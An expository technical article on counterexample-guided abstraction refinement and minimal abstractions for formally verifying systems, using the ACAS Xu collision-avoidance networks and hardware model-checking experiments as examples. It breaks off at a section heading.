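# Abstraction refinement for proving AI-enabled systems safe with small models

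## Why the full model is often too large to check

Abstraction refinement is a family of methods for proving a system safe by checking a simplified version of it. The methods come from model checking, a branch of computer science that uses programs to search every behaviour a hardware or software design can have for one that breaks a stated rule. Many designs have far more behaviours than any program can explore. Researchers therefore check a simpler model, called an abstraction, in place of the full model (or concrete model), and add detail back only where the proof needs it.

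Systems with a neural network inside are obvious candidates for this treatment, because even a small network can defeat an exact check.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its engineers first computed a table of scores for each advisory in each situation on a grid. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. They trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

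Seven variables describe an encounter between the aircraft (the "ownship") and an intruder: the distance between them, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time left until vertical separation runs out, and the previous advisory. Julian and colleagues split the data into 45 combinations of the last two variables and trained a small network for each. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories. In the prototype that verification researchers use, each network has 300 hidden neurons, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

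A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x). The neuron is active if the sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive if the sum is negative and becomes 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each between its inputs and its outputs.

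Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, give an example small enough to work by hand. One input x feeds two hidden neurons, with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds the first neuron's value to twice the second's:

N(x) = max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x)

An input of 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3. An input of −3 gives 0 + 6 = 6.

The verification question is whether, for a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a limit c, N(x) is at most c for every x that satisfies P. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, asked ten questions of roughly this kind about ACAS Xu. The first is whether the score for "clear of conflict" always stays at or below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. A verifier, the program that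 answers such questions, usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P and has N(x) > c. If there is none, the property holds.

Adding a few neurons turns many other questions into questions about one output and one limit. Suppose a designer wants to know whether output y₂ can exceed y₁ or y₃. Elboher and colleagues add one neuron that computes max(0, y₂ − y₁), another that computes max(0, y₂ − y₃), and a third that sums them. The sum is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of the others.

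Image classifiers are the other common test cases. MNIST contains handwritten digits, with 784 grey pixels per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, with 3,072 input values each. These classifiers are usually checked for local robustness, which means that the label stays the same even if every pixel changes by up to some small amount. For this property, N(x) is the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct one, and the limit c is 0.

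### Why exact checking is hard

Without ReLUs, the network would be a linear function, and linear programming could find its largest value in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size). ReLUs make the function nonlinear. If a verifier fixes each neuron as active or inactive, the network becomes linear again for the inputs that fit that choice, and linear programming works. But n neurons allow up to 2^n choices, which means at most four for the toy network above and up to 2^300, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, for an ACAS Xu network.

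In practice, a verifier can skip most combinations of neuron states. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds on each neuron's value during the search, and often found that once they had fixed the states of about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined the rest. Their program still ran out of time on one property that covered almost the whole input range of a single network.

Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in every case, because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of statements of the form "A or B or C", and the task is to make them all true at once. With 1 for true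 and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. The sum of these values for m statements reaches m only when every statement is true, so a verifier that could quickly determine whether the sum can reach m would also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found two gaps in the proof. First, network inputs are real numbers, and the part of the network meant to keep them close to 0 or 1 let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Second, to show that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, the original proof used an input as the solution, without showing that the input can be written in a reasonably short form.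 Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of active and inactive neurons and left the rest to a linear program. They also showed that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, but otherwise stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifiers have improved a great deal on the cases people care about. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which once took days. But an ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, while the largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million. Size is also not the only factor that makes a network hard to check. On six mid-sized image classifiers, all trained with methods that aim for provable robustness,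 a leading verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. For CIFAR-10 with small pixel changes, widening the network raised the share of unanswered queries from 6.6% to 14.3%. With larger pixel changes, the extra width made no difference.

### From one call to a closed loop

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of network calls, because the system runs in a closed loop. The network outputs an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later a network runs again on the new geometry. Proving that the system orders a turn whenever an intruder is dead ahead therefore doesn't prove that the turn comes early enough, or that a later advisory won't undo it.

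To prove a system safe, a verifier must keep track of the states of the whole system, and each new variable multiplies their number. This is called state explosion. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) lists the grid behind a recent version of the lookup tables: 10 values for the time to loss of vertical separation, 12 for each of two speeds, 41 for distance and 39 for each of two angles. That makes nearly 90 million states per table, and there are five tables, one for each previous advisory. Adding a variable with only ten values would make each table ten times larger. The number of possible advisory sequences also multiplies with each time step. If any of five advisories can come each second, there are almost ten million possible sequences in ten seconds.

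Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the full range of speeds and angles. They worked backwards from the near-collisions, where the aircraft have less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. They divided these states into cells, using 4 divisions for relative position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the vertical gap was closing. That makes 1,267,200 cells, and halving the width of each would multiply the count by 32. For every cell, they computed which states could lead there one second earlier, and repeated the step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were out of range of each other. To keep the work finite, they changed the system so that it rounds each state to a grid before a network runs.

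The proof failed within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the failures on the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. They obtained a proof for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the system with rounding.

### Proving safety on a simpler model

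An over-approximation is an abstraction that allows every behaviour of the full model and possibly more. For a single network call and an upper limit, it can be any function M that is never lower than N. A proof on M then carries over to N:

1. N(x) ≤ M(x) for every x that satisfies P.
2. M(x) ≤ c for every x that satisfies P.
3. So N(x) ≤ c for every x that satisfies P.

In the toy network, let P be the condition that x lies between −1 and 2. The first neuron's value is then at most 2 and the second's at most 1, so the constant M(x) = 2 + 2 · 1 = 4 is never lower than N. If the limit is 5, M stays below it, which proves the property for N with almost no work. If the limit is 3, M exceeds it everywhere, including at x = 1, but N(1) is 1 and N never rises above 2 in this range. The counterexample x = 1 is therefore spurious, meaning that it breaks the limit in the abstraction but not in the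 full model. M is too high because it is computed as if both neurons could reach their maximums together, when they are never active at the same time. Refinement restores some of that lost detail, and the core of the method is a loop that uses spurious counterexamples to choose which detail to restore.

An under-approximation, by contrast, allows only behaviours of the full model, so any violation in it is real, but finding none does not prove the full model safe. Katz and colleagues describe a simple example. If a neuron's sum can fall only very slightly below zero, the verifier ignores the negative values and treats the neuron as always active, which saves a case split.

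The same definitions apply to closed loops, with runs of the system in place of single inputs. Bak and Tran's rounded system is neither kind of approximation, because rounding can change an advisory in either direction. They therefore had to replay its failures on the original networks, and their proof for fast ownships doesn't apply to those networks.

### Soundness, completeness and testing

A verification method is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe. It is complete if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. Checking all 2^n cases is sound and complete, but infeasible for 300 neurons. A method that tries one over-approximation and returns "unknown" when the proof fails is sound but incomplete. SobolBox, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues evaluated, is unsound, as stated in its own description. It samples a network's outputs and reports that a property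 holds if the sampled range contains no violation.

The implementation of a sound method can also be unsound. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to their program, because it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The field takes wrong answers seriously enough that the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, compared with the 10 it awards for a correct one.

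Testing gives weaker assurance than verification because it runs the system only on selected inputs, whereas verification covers every input that satisfies P. Engineers had put ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran one hundred batches of that size, under the same assumptions as their attempted proof. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 near-collisions on average. With the vertical gap closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. The simulations also missed whole regions. At equal altitude, none of the 150 million runs produced a near-collision with the ownship flying faster than 452.3 feet per second, yet the backward search found one at 881.6.

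Targeted attacks, which follow a network's gradients towards bad outputs, do better than random sampling but share its limit. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) points out that an attack that finds nothing does not guarantee that the region is safe.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers the property as written, which may not be quite the right one. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and found violations in 35 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

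A proof also covers only the model it is about, so a proof about the ACAS Xu networks doesn't cover the lookup tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks with the tables. The networks produced the same advisory in only 57% to 70% of the states where the table's advisory is a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94%, but for a larger single network and a table with fewer entries, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

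The full model also includes the physical world, which Bak and Tran simplified. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also checked for collisions only once a second. These assumptions favour the system, which makes the failures they found more worrying. A proof under the same assumptions would not cover a noisy sensor, a slow pilot or an intruder that turns.

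## The counterexample-guided refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is an automatic method for finding which details an abstraction needs. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) gave the loop its standard form in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They designed it for hardware, where the full model is a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each state assigns a value to every variable in the design, and a run is a sequence of states, each with a transition to the next.

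The loop has four steps:

1. Build a small initial abstraction by putting the states into groups.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it holds on the full model, and the loop stops.
3. If the check returns a counterexample, replay it on the full model. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real, and the loop stops.
4. If the replay fails, the counterexample is spurious. Split a group so that this counterexample disappears, and go back to step 2.

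Versions for neural networks follow the same steps, but many of them merge and split neurons instead of states.

### Existential abstraction

A map h defines the abstraction. It sends every state of the full model to an abstract state, so each abstract state stands for a group of full states. Clarke and colleagues use existential abstraction, which has two rules:

- An abstract state is initial if at least one full state in its group is initial.
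- Abstract state A has a transition to abstract state B if at least one full state in A has a transition to at least one full state in B.

These rules produce an over-approximation. Whenever the full model has a transition from s to t, the abstraction has one from h(s) to h(t), so every run s₁, s₂, s₃, … of the full model has a matching abstract run h(s₁), h(s₂), h(s₃), …. But an abstract run may have no matching run in the full model, because it can enter a group through one full state and leave through another that the full model can't reach from the first.

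A traffic light, for example, goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose h keeps red as its own state and groups green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, so the abstraction allows a run that leaves red and stays in "go" forever. The real light always returns to red, so this run is a spurious counterexample to the property "the light always turns red again".

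### The preservation theorem

Step 2 relies on the theorem that, under two conditions, a property that holds on the abstraction also holds on the full model.

First, each basic statement in the property, such as "the light is red", must be true in all the states in a group or false in all of them. Otherwise a group could contain both safe and unsafe states, and its abstract state could not be labeled as either.

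Second, the property must be about all runs. "No run reaches a collision" qualifies, but "some run reaches the runway" doesn't, because that run might exist only in the abstraction. The theorem covers every property in ACTL*, a formal language for claims about what happens always, eventually or next in every run.

For a simple safety property, the proof is short. Suppose the full model has a run s₁, …, sₙ that ends in an unsafe state. The abstraction then has the run h(s₁), …, h(sₙ), and by the first condition h(sₙ) is unsafe too. So if no abstract run reaches an unsafe state, no full run does either. In the longer journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues derive the general theorem from the same fact, that the abstraction can match every move of the full model.

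### Building the first abstraction

The program builds the first grouping of states from the text of the hardware design, which contains rules such as "if x < y, add 1 to x". It collects all the conditions in these rules and in the property, and puts two states in the same group if each condition is either true in both or false in both. This grouping automatically meets the theorem's first condition.

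Clarke and colleagues give an example with two variables, x and y, that can each be 0, 1 or 2, and a reset signal that is on or off. The conditions are x = y, x < y, y = 2 and "reset is on". The nine pairs (x, y) fall into five groups:

- (0,0) and (1,1)
- (0,1)
- (0,2) and (1,2)
- (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1)
- (2,2)

With the reset signal included, 18 full states become 10 abstract ones.

Variables that share a condition, directly or through a chain of other conditions, form a cluster, and each cluster gets its own map. In the example, x and y form one cluster and the reset signal forms another. Earlier work used a separate map for every variable, which is simpler but rules out most groupings. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to map the nine (x, y) pairs to four abstract states, and only 64 of them map x and y separately.

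The exact abstraction depends on all the transitions of the full model, which may be too many to compute. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) had already shown how to derive a coarser over-approximation directly from the program text. It is still sound but allows more false behaviour. In an example from the 2003 article, a car may drive only when a traffic light is green. A verifier can prove that the car never drives on red if it combines the car and the light before simplifying, but not if it simplifies each one first. The implementation therefore chooses between the exact and the coarse method separately for each cluster.

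### Replaying a counterexample

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the replay with a model of twelve states, numbered 1 to 12. The map puts them in groups of three:

h(x) = ⌊(x − 1)/3⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "round down", so states 1, 2 and 3 go to abstract state 1, states 4, 5 and 6 go to abstract state 2, and so on. We call the four groups A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6}, C = {7, 8, 9} and D = {10, 11, 12}. Suppose the check on the abstraction returns the counterexample A, B, C, D.

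The program replays it by computing, for each step, the set of all full states that a real run could have reached by then. The first set, S₁, contains the initial states in the first group. Each later set Sᵢ contains the states in group i that have a transition from some state in Sᵢ₋₁. The counterexample is real exactly when none of these sets is empty. In the example:

- S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, because all three states in A are initial.
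- S₂ = {4, 5, 6}, because transitions from A lead to every state in B.
- S₃ = {9}, because transitions from B lead to 9 but not to 7 or 8.
- S₄ is empty, because 9 has no transition to any state in D.

The counterexample is therefore spurious. This conclusion is justified because the program tracks whole sets. If it had followed a single run and got stuck, another run through the same groups might still have reached D.

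A real design has too many states to list one by one, so the implementation stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that can often represent an enormous set compactly. It computes each step on the whole set at once.

### Splitting a group

The replay also locates the fault. It got as far as C and no further, so C is the group to split. Its three states play different roles:

- State 9 is a dead end. A real run can reach it along the counterexample, but can't continue to D.
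- State 7 is a "bad" state. No real run reaches it along the counterexample, but it has a transition to D, and this is why the abstraction has a transition from C to D.
- State 8 is irrelevant. No real run reaches it along the counterexample, and it has no transition to D.

The false run enters C at 9 and leaves it from 7, so any split of C that separates 7 from 9 removes the run. One choice is {7, 8} and {9}. B then has a transition only to {9}, which has none to D, although {7, 8} still has one. Splitting C into {7} and {8, 9} also works. Splitting it into {8} and {7, 9} doesn't, because the abstraction could still go from B to {7, 9} and on to D.

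After the split, the abstraction has five states instead of four, and the verifier checks it again. It might find another counterexample, perhaps one that reaches state 7 by a different route. If that route exists in the full model, the next replay will succeed and reveal a real violation.

In a design with several variables, the program splits the variables' ranges, and the choice of split affects how fast the abstraction grows. In one example from the 2003 article, a group contains nine states, formed by three values of each of two variables. One valid refinement divides the group into six smaller groups, and another into only four. Finding the smallest refinement is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a shortcut that treats the irrelevant states as bad and separates the dead ends from everything else.

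This version of the problem can be solved quickly. For each cluster, the program compares every pair of values that the abstraction currently treats as the same. It keeps a pair together only if replacing one value with the other never turns a dead-end state into another kind of state. This produces the coarsest split that separates the dead ends from all other states, though a coarser split might have been enough to remove the counterexample.

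### Counterexamples that repeat forever

The traffic light's counterexample is infinite because the light stays in "go" forever. The program can't replay an infinite run, but it can check the counterexample by replaying a finite number of repetitions. Suppose the smallest group in the repeating part contains m full states. A real run that visits this group m + 1 times must visit one of its states twice, and it can then repeat the stretch between those two visits forever. So if the program can replay m + 1 visits to the group, the infinite counterexample is real.

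In the example, "go" contains two states, so three visits in a row are enough. The first visit is at green, the second is at yellow, and the third is impossible because yellow leads only to red. Yellow is therefore the dead end and green is the bad state, and the program must separate them.

### When the loop stops

The loop always stops on a finite model, because every refinement adds at least one abstract state and each abstract state must contain at least one full state. If the full model has n states and the first abstraction has k, there can be at most n − k refinements, which is eight for the twelve-state model.

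If the loop refines as far as it can, every group contains exactly one state. The abstraction is then identical to the full model, so any counterexample in it is real. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the method is complete for properties whose counterexamples are finite runs or runs that end in a repeating part.

If the property depends on every detail, the loop ends up rebuilding the full model, after also running all the failed checks. In the small traffic light example, separating green from yellow restores the original three states. The guarantee has little practical value for a large design, since a circuit with 500 one-bit memory elements can have up to 2^500 states. For such a design, the loop needs to find an answer after a few refinements, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

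The loop may never stop on an infinite model. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. Its states are all the integers, and the property is that it never equals −1. The first abstraction has two groups, {−1} and everything else, with a transition from "everything else" to {−1} because −2 leads to −1. The replay starts at 0 and fails because the next state is 1, not −1, so 0 is a dead end.

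Using the shortcut above, the program separates 0 from the rest. The next false run goes from 0 to the remaining group and then to −1. The dead end is now 1, then 2, then 3, and so on without end. Separating the bad states instead also continues forever, removing −2, then −3, then −4. A single split between the negative numbers and the rest would have proved the property.

In *Path Invariants*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues attribute this kind of limitation in software verification to refinements that remove one impossible path at a time. A loop that can run any number of times may produce infinitely many such paths. They instead treat the counterexample as a small program, loops included, so that one refinement can handle all the repetitions.

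The problem matters for physical systems because positions and speeds are real numbers, so the model has infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by rounding the states to a grid, but this changes the system.

### The precursor: localization reduction

The idea of refining a model with its own counterexamples is older than the 2000 paper. Robert Kurshan, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, described one such method, localization reduction, in a 1994 book. The method begins with the parts of the design closest to the property in a graph of which variables depend on which. Every other variable becomes free, meaning it can take any value at any step. If the resulting counterexample is spurious, the method restores some of the missing variables and tries again.

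Freeing a variable gives an over-approximation, because its real values are always among those allowed. The map h then groups all the states that differ only in the freed variables.

The main change in 2000 was to allow levels of detail between "free" and "fully restored". In the earlier example, localization reduction must either ignore y or keep all three of its values. The map of Clarke and colleagues can record just two facts about y, whether it equals 2 and how it compares with x, so each refinement can add much less detail. To choose a refinement, Kurshan's method selects variables with the help of the dependency graph, whereas the newer method finds which full states caused the false transition and separates them.

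The two methods still have a lot in common. The 2000 implementation also frees variables that are farther from the property than a cut-off set by the user. In 2015 the main conference on computer-aided verification gave its annual award jointly to the developers of both methods (TU Wien Informatics, *Helmut Veith receives CAV Award*, 2015).

### The original experiments

Clarke and colleagues built the loop into NuSMV, an existing model checker, and ran their experiments on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro computer with 1 GB of memory. The baseline was NuSMV with "cone of influence" reduction, which deletes variables that can't affect the property. This is a fair comparison because the baseline also removes obviously unnecessary detail, so the loop can't outperform it just by doing that.

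The 2000 paper covers the first five designs in this table, and the 2003 article adds three industrial designs from Synopsys, a chip-design software company. The third column gives the number of variables that the initial abstraction simplified. This number can vary with the property.

| Design | Size in bits | Variables simplified at the start | Baseline (seconds) | With the loop (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
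| gigamax | 16 | 9 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| guidance | 55 | 34–39 of 40 | 35 | 30 |
| p-queue | 37 | 5 of 12 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| waterpress | 21 | 4 of 6 | 273 | 170 |
| PCI bus | 89 | 12–13 of 50 | 2,343 | 546 |
| ind1 | 72 | 50 of 72 | 99 | 9 |
| ind2 | 101 | 84 of 101 | 486 | 33 |
| ind3 | 190 | 173 of 190 | 617 | 15 |

All eight designs took less time to verify with the loop, but the savings varied widely. The loop saved only a tenth of a second each on gigamax and p-queue, while verification was about four times faster for the PCI bus design and about 41 times faster for ind3. Among the three industrial designs, the speed-up was largest where the abstraction could simplify the largest share of the variables. This pattern didn't hold for all eight designs, since the abstraction simplified almost all the variables in the guidance design but saved only five seconds.

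The memory savings were also uneven. For the PCI bus, the additional memory needed during the check fell from 926,443 to 350,226 diagram nodes, but building the model took about 30% more nodes than before. Only waterpress, which dropped from 129,595 nodes to 3,335, reached the order-of-magnitude saving during the check that Clarke and colleagues describe.

The most impressive result was on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. Two leading model checkers, NuSMV with the cone of influence reduction and Bwolen Yang's version of SMV, failed to verify it. The loop simplified 144 of about 350 variables and, after three refinements, found a previously unknown bug.

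However, Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the processor before the loop started. The original design had about 61,500 lines of code. The engineers first left out three large units, which reduced the design to about 4,000 one-bit registers, and then removed the data paths by hand, which left about 500. The result therefore shows that automatic abstraction could finish a job that engineers had begun by hand. Clarke and colleagues don't report how long the loop took.

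### An independent test

Barner, Geist and Gringauze, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, tried the method on harder cases from IBM's design groups. *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking* (2002) reports that their implementation of the 2000 algorithm ran out of memory on many of these cases. They traced much of the trouble to the replay in step 3, which runs on the full model instead of the small one used for the check in step 2. The sets of matching states can become too large to store.

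Barner and colleagues replay the counterexample in layers. The program adds a few variables to the abstraction, replays the counterexample on this intermediate model, and adds more only if the replay succeeds. It can often detect a spurious counterexample long before restoring all the variables. A second variant follows only some of the matching states at each step and backtracks if it gets stuck. Both variants return to the simpler abstractions of localization reduction, in which each variable is either free or fully restored. Barner and colleagues judged that the more general maps required extra refinements and brought little benefit.

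They compared the methods on eight safety properties, using a 375 MHz machine with a 1 GB memory limit. The last column gives the faster of the two layered variants.

| Design | Variables | Does the property hold? | Direct check | 2000 algorithm | Layered replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiniband 1 | 396 | yes | out of memory | out of memory | 54 s |
| Infiniband 2 | 377 | yes | out of memory | 0.95 s | 4.19 s |
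| Ethernet 1 | 86 | yes | 1,601 s | 657 s | 243 s |
| CPU 1 | 123 | yes | 599 s | out of memory | 85 s |
| Queue CRM | 79 | yes | 148 s | 75 s | 28 s |
| Ethernet 2 | 156 | yes | out of memory | 14,211 s | 9.4 s |
| CPU 2 | 105 | no | 595 s | no result given | 229 s |
| CPU 3 | 167 | no | 1,943 s | out of memory | 1,096 s |

The 2000 algorithm solved two cases that were too large for the direct check and roughly halved the time on two others. But it ran out of memory on CPU 1 and CPU 3, which the direct check had solved. On Infiniband 2, the first abstraction was sufficient, so there was no counterexample to replay and layering only added overhead.

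The method helped most when the property was true. The loop can complete a proof on a small abstraction, but it has to confirm a violation by replaying it on the full model, and it usually needs more refinements to find a real one. On CPU 3, one of the layered variants took 28,963 seconds, about fifteen times as long as the direct check.

Barner and colleagues chose hard cases. When they tried a public benchmark set, most of the direct checks finished in under a second, so the loop could not save any time on them.

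## What the smallest sufficient abstraction is and how it is searched for

The refinement loop only adds detail and stops at the first abstraction that proves the property, so that abstraction may include detail the proof doesn't need. Finding the least detail that suffices for a proof is a separate problem. Much of the work on it comes from static analysis, which checks a program's code without running it.

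### Sufficient, minimal and minimum

Suppose an abstraction can include or leave out each of n details, such as a variable that it tracks exactly or a neuron that it keeps separate from the others. An abstraction is then a set of details, and there are 2^n such sets. One abstraction is coarser than another if it contains only some of the other's details, so the coarsest is the empty set and the finest contains all n details. *Learning Minimal Abstractions* (Liang, Tripp and Naik, 2011) describes abstractions this way and points out that many common families fit the description.

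- An abstraction is sufficient if the verifier can prove the property on it.
- It is minimal if it is sufficient and stops being so when any of its details are dropped, singly or together.
- It is minimum if it is sufficient and no sufficient abstraction has fewer details.

Every minimum abstraction is minimal, but a minimal one can be larger than the minimum. Suppose there are five details, a to e, and a set of them suffices exactly when it contains {a, b} or {c, d, e}. A program starts with all five and tries to drop them in alphabetical order. It can drop a and then b, because {c, d, e} suffices, but it then has to keep c, d and e. The result is minimal, but it has three details and the minimum, {a, b}, has two.

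In reverse alphabetical order, the program would drop e, d and c and end with {a, b}. The first detail it drops decides the outcome here, because dropping a or b rules out the smaller set, and dropping c, d or e rules out the larger one.

There may also be no sufficient abstraction, either because the property is false or because even the finest abstraction in the family leaves out something the proof needs.

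### Monotonicity

Most searches assume monotonicity, which means that if an abstraction suffices, every refinement of it does too. This makes sense for over-approximations, because a refinement can remove false behaviours but can't add new ones. A successful check therefore shows that every finer abstraction suffices, and a failed check rules out every coarser one. The search also needs to try dropping each detail only once, because if the proof fails without detail c while a and b are still present, it will also fail without c after a and b are dropped.

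In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for small circuits, which are parts of a neural network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. They show that without monotonicity, a circuit can fail when any one component is removed but still work when two are removed together. In their toy example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the correct output is x₂. The network combines its components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One circuit has three components with the values x₂, x₁ and x₁. Its output is correct because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit containing only x₂.

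A program that drops one component at a time gets stuck at three components. Monotonicity fails here because adding one copy of x₁ to the correct one-component circuit makes it incorrect. Hadad and colleagues also consider a search that goes through the components repeatedly until none can be dropped. This search can take on the order of n² checks, and even then guarantees only that no single component can be dropped from the result.

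A time or memory limit can break monotonicity too. A refinement usually makes the model larger, so a verifier may finish a proof on a small abstraction and run out of time on a finer one. Zhang, Naik and Yang report in *Finding Optimum Abstractions in Parametric Dataflow Analysis* (2013) that one of their analyses ran out of memory with the finest abstraction even on their smallest test program, yet could prove most of the provable queries with only one or two details. A search that took the memory failure to mean that all coarser abstractions would fail too would have missed these proofs.

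The search is still sound under limits like these, as long as it accepts an abstraction only after a completed proof, but the abstraction it finds may not be the smallest. If the check without some detail times out, a conservative search keeps that detail, even though the proof may not need it.

### The cheapest way to remove one counterexample

Each split in the refinement loop is a smaller version of the same problem. It must separate a group's dead ends from its bad states, ideally with as few new groups as possible. Finding this coarsest refinement is NP-hard in general, but Clarke and colleagues showed that it takes polynomial time if every state in the group is either a dead end or bad.

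To see why the irrelevant states matter, suppose a group contains the four combinations of two variables, x and y, which can each be 1 or 2. Each variable has its own map, so the program can split the group only by the value of x, by the value of y, or by both.

If (1, 1) is a dead end and (2, 1) is bad, the program has to split x to separate them, because they differ only in x. When every state is either a dead end or bad, the splits that pairs like this require are enough to separate all the dead ends from all the bad states, so the program doesn't have to choose between splits.

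Now suppose (1, 1) is a dead end, (2, 2) is bad and the other two states are irrelevant. Splitting either x or y is enough to separate the dead end from the bad state. A large group can contain many such choices, and a split that separates one pair may not separate another. Clarke and colleagues relate the task to Partition into Cliques, a known hard problem that asks for the points of a graph to be divided into a given number of groups so that all the points in each group are connected to one another.

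Treating irrelevant states as bad avoids the choice, but it can create more groups than necessary. In the example, the program then has to separate (1, 1) from both (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it splits both variables and produces four groups when two would be enough. Clarke and colleagues still report good results with this shortcut in practice.

### Why cheap refinements can add up to a large abstraction

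Even if the loop could always find the coarsest refinement, it might not end with the smallest abstraction, because it deals with one counterexample at a time. In the example with details a to e, suppose there are six possible spurious counterexamples. Each disappears if the abstraction includes at least one of two details:

- a or c
- a or d
- a or e
- b or c
- b or d
- b or e

To remove all six counterexamples, an abstraction needs either both a and b, or all of c, d and e. The loop starts with no details. Suppose it finds the "a or c" counterexample and adds a. It then finds "b or c" and adds c, "b or d" and adds d, and finally "b or e" and adds e.

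Each refinement added one detail, the least it could add, but the loop ends with {a, c, d, e}, twice the size of the minimum. This set isn't minimal either, because a is no longer necessary. Adding b at the second step would have finished the proof, but the loop could not determine this from the counterexample at that step.

### Search directions and the number of verifier calls

The loop starts with coarse abstractions and refines them, so its early checks run on small models and it may never need to build a large one.

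A search from fine to coarse starts with a sufficient abstraction and drops details for as long as the proof holds. With monotonicity, one pass through the details ends at a minimal abstraction. However, the search can't begin until the verifier completes a check on the finest abstraction, and passing that check already proves the property. This direction therefore makes sense mainly when the minimal abstraction has a use beyond proving the property.

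A program can also combine the two by running the loop until it finds a sufficient abstraction and then dropping what it can. Starting from {a, c, d, e}, four more calls to the verifier would show that a can be dropped and that c, d and e have to stay. All of these calls are on small abstractions, but the result is still not the minimum. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, combine the directions differently. To find a small set of input features that explains a network's decision, they first drop features on a much smaller network and then continue on finer versions of that smaller network.

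The number of calls depends heavily on how many details the proof needs. Suppose there are 1,024 details and the proof needs exactly two of them. Trying to drop the details one at a time takes 1,024 calls.

Repeated halving takes about 20 calls. The program first checks whether details 1 to 512 suffice. They don't, so it tries 1 to 768, which do. Ten such calls show that the first 700 details suffice and the first 699 don't. The program can therefore drop everything after 700 but must keep 700 itself. A second search of up to ten calls, with detail 700 always included, finds detail 300 in the same way.

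Halving takes about log₂ n calls to find each needed detail, which is ten calls when n is 1,024. If the proof needs more than about 100 of the 1,024 details, dropping them one at a time takes fewer calls.

Any method needs at least s failed calls to confirm that a set of s details is minimal. Showing that one detail is necessary requires a call in which the proof fails with that detail missing and the rest of the set present, and a single failed call can show this for only one detail.

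### Random coarsening: Liang, Tripp and Naik

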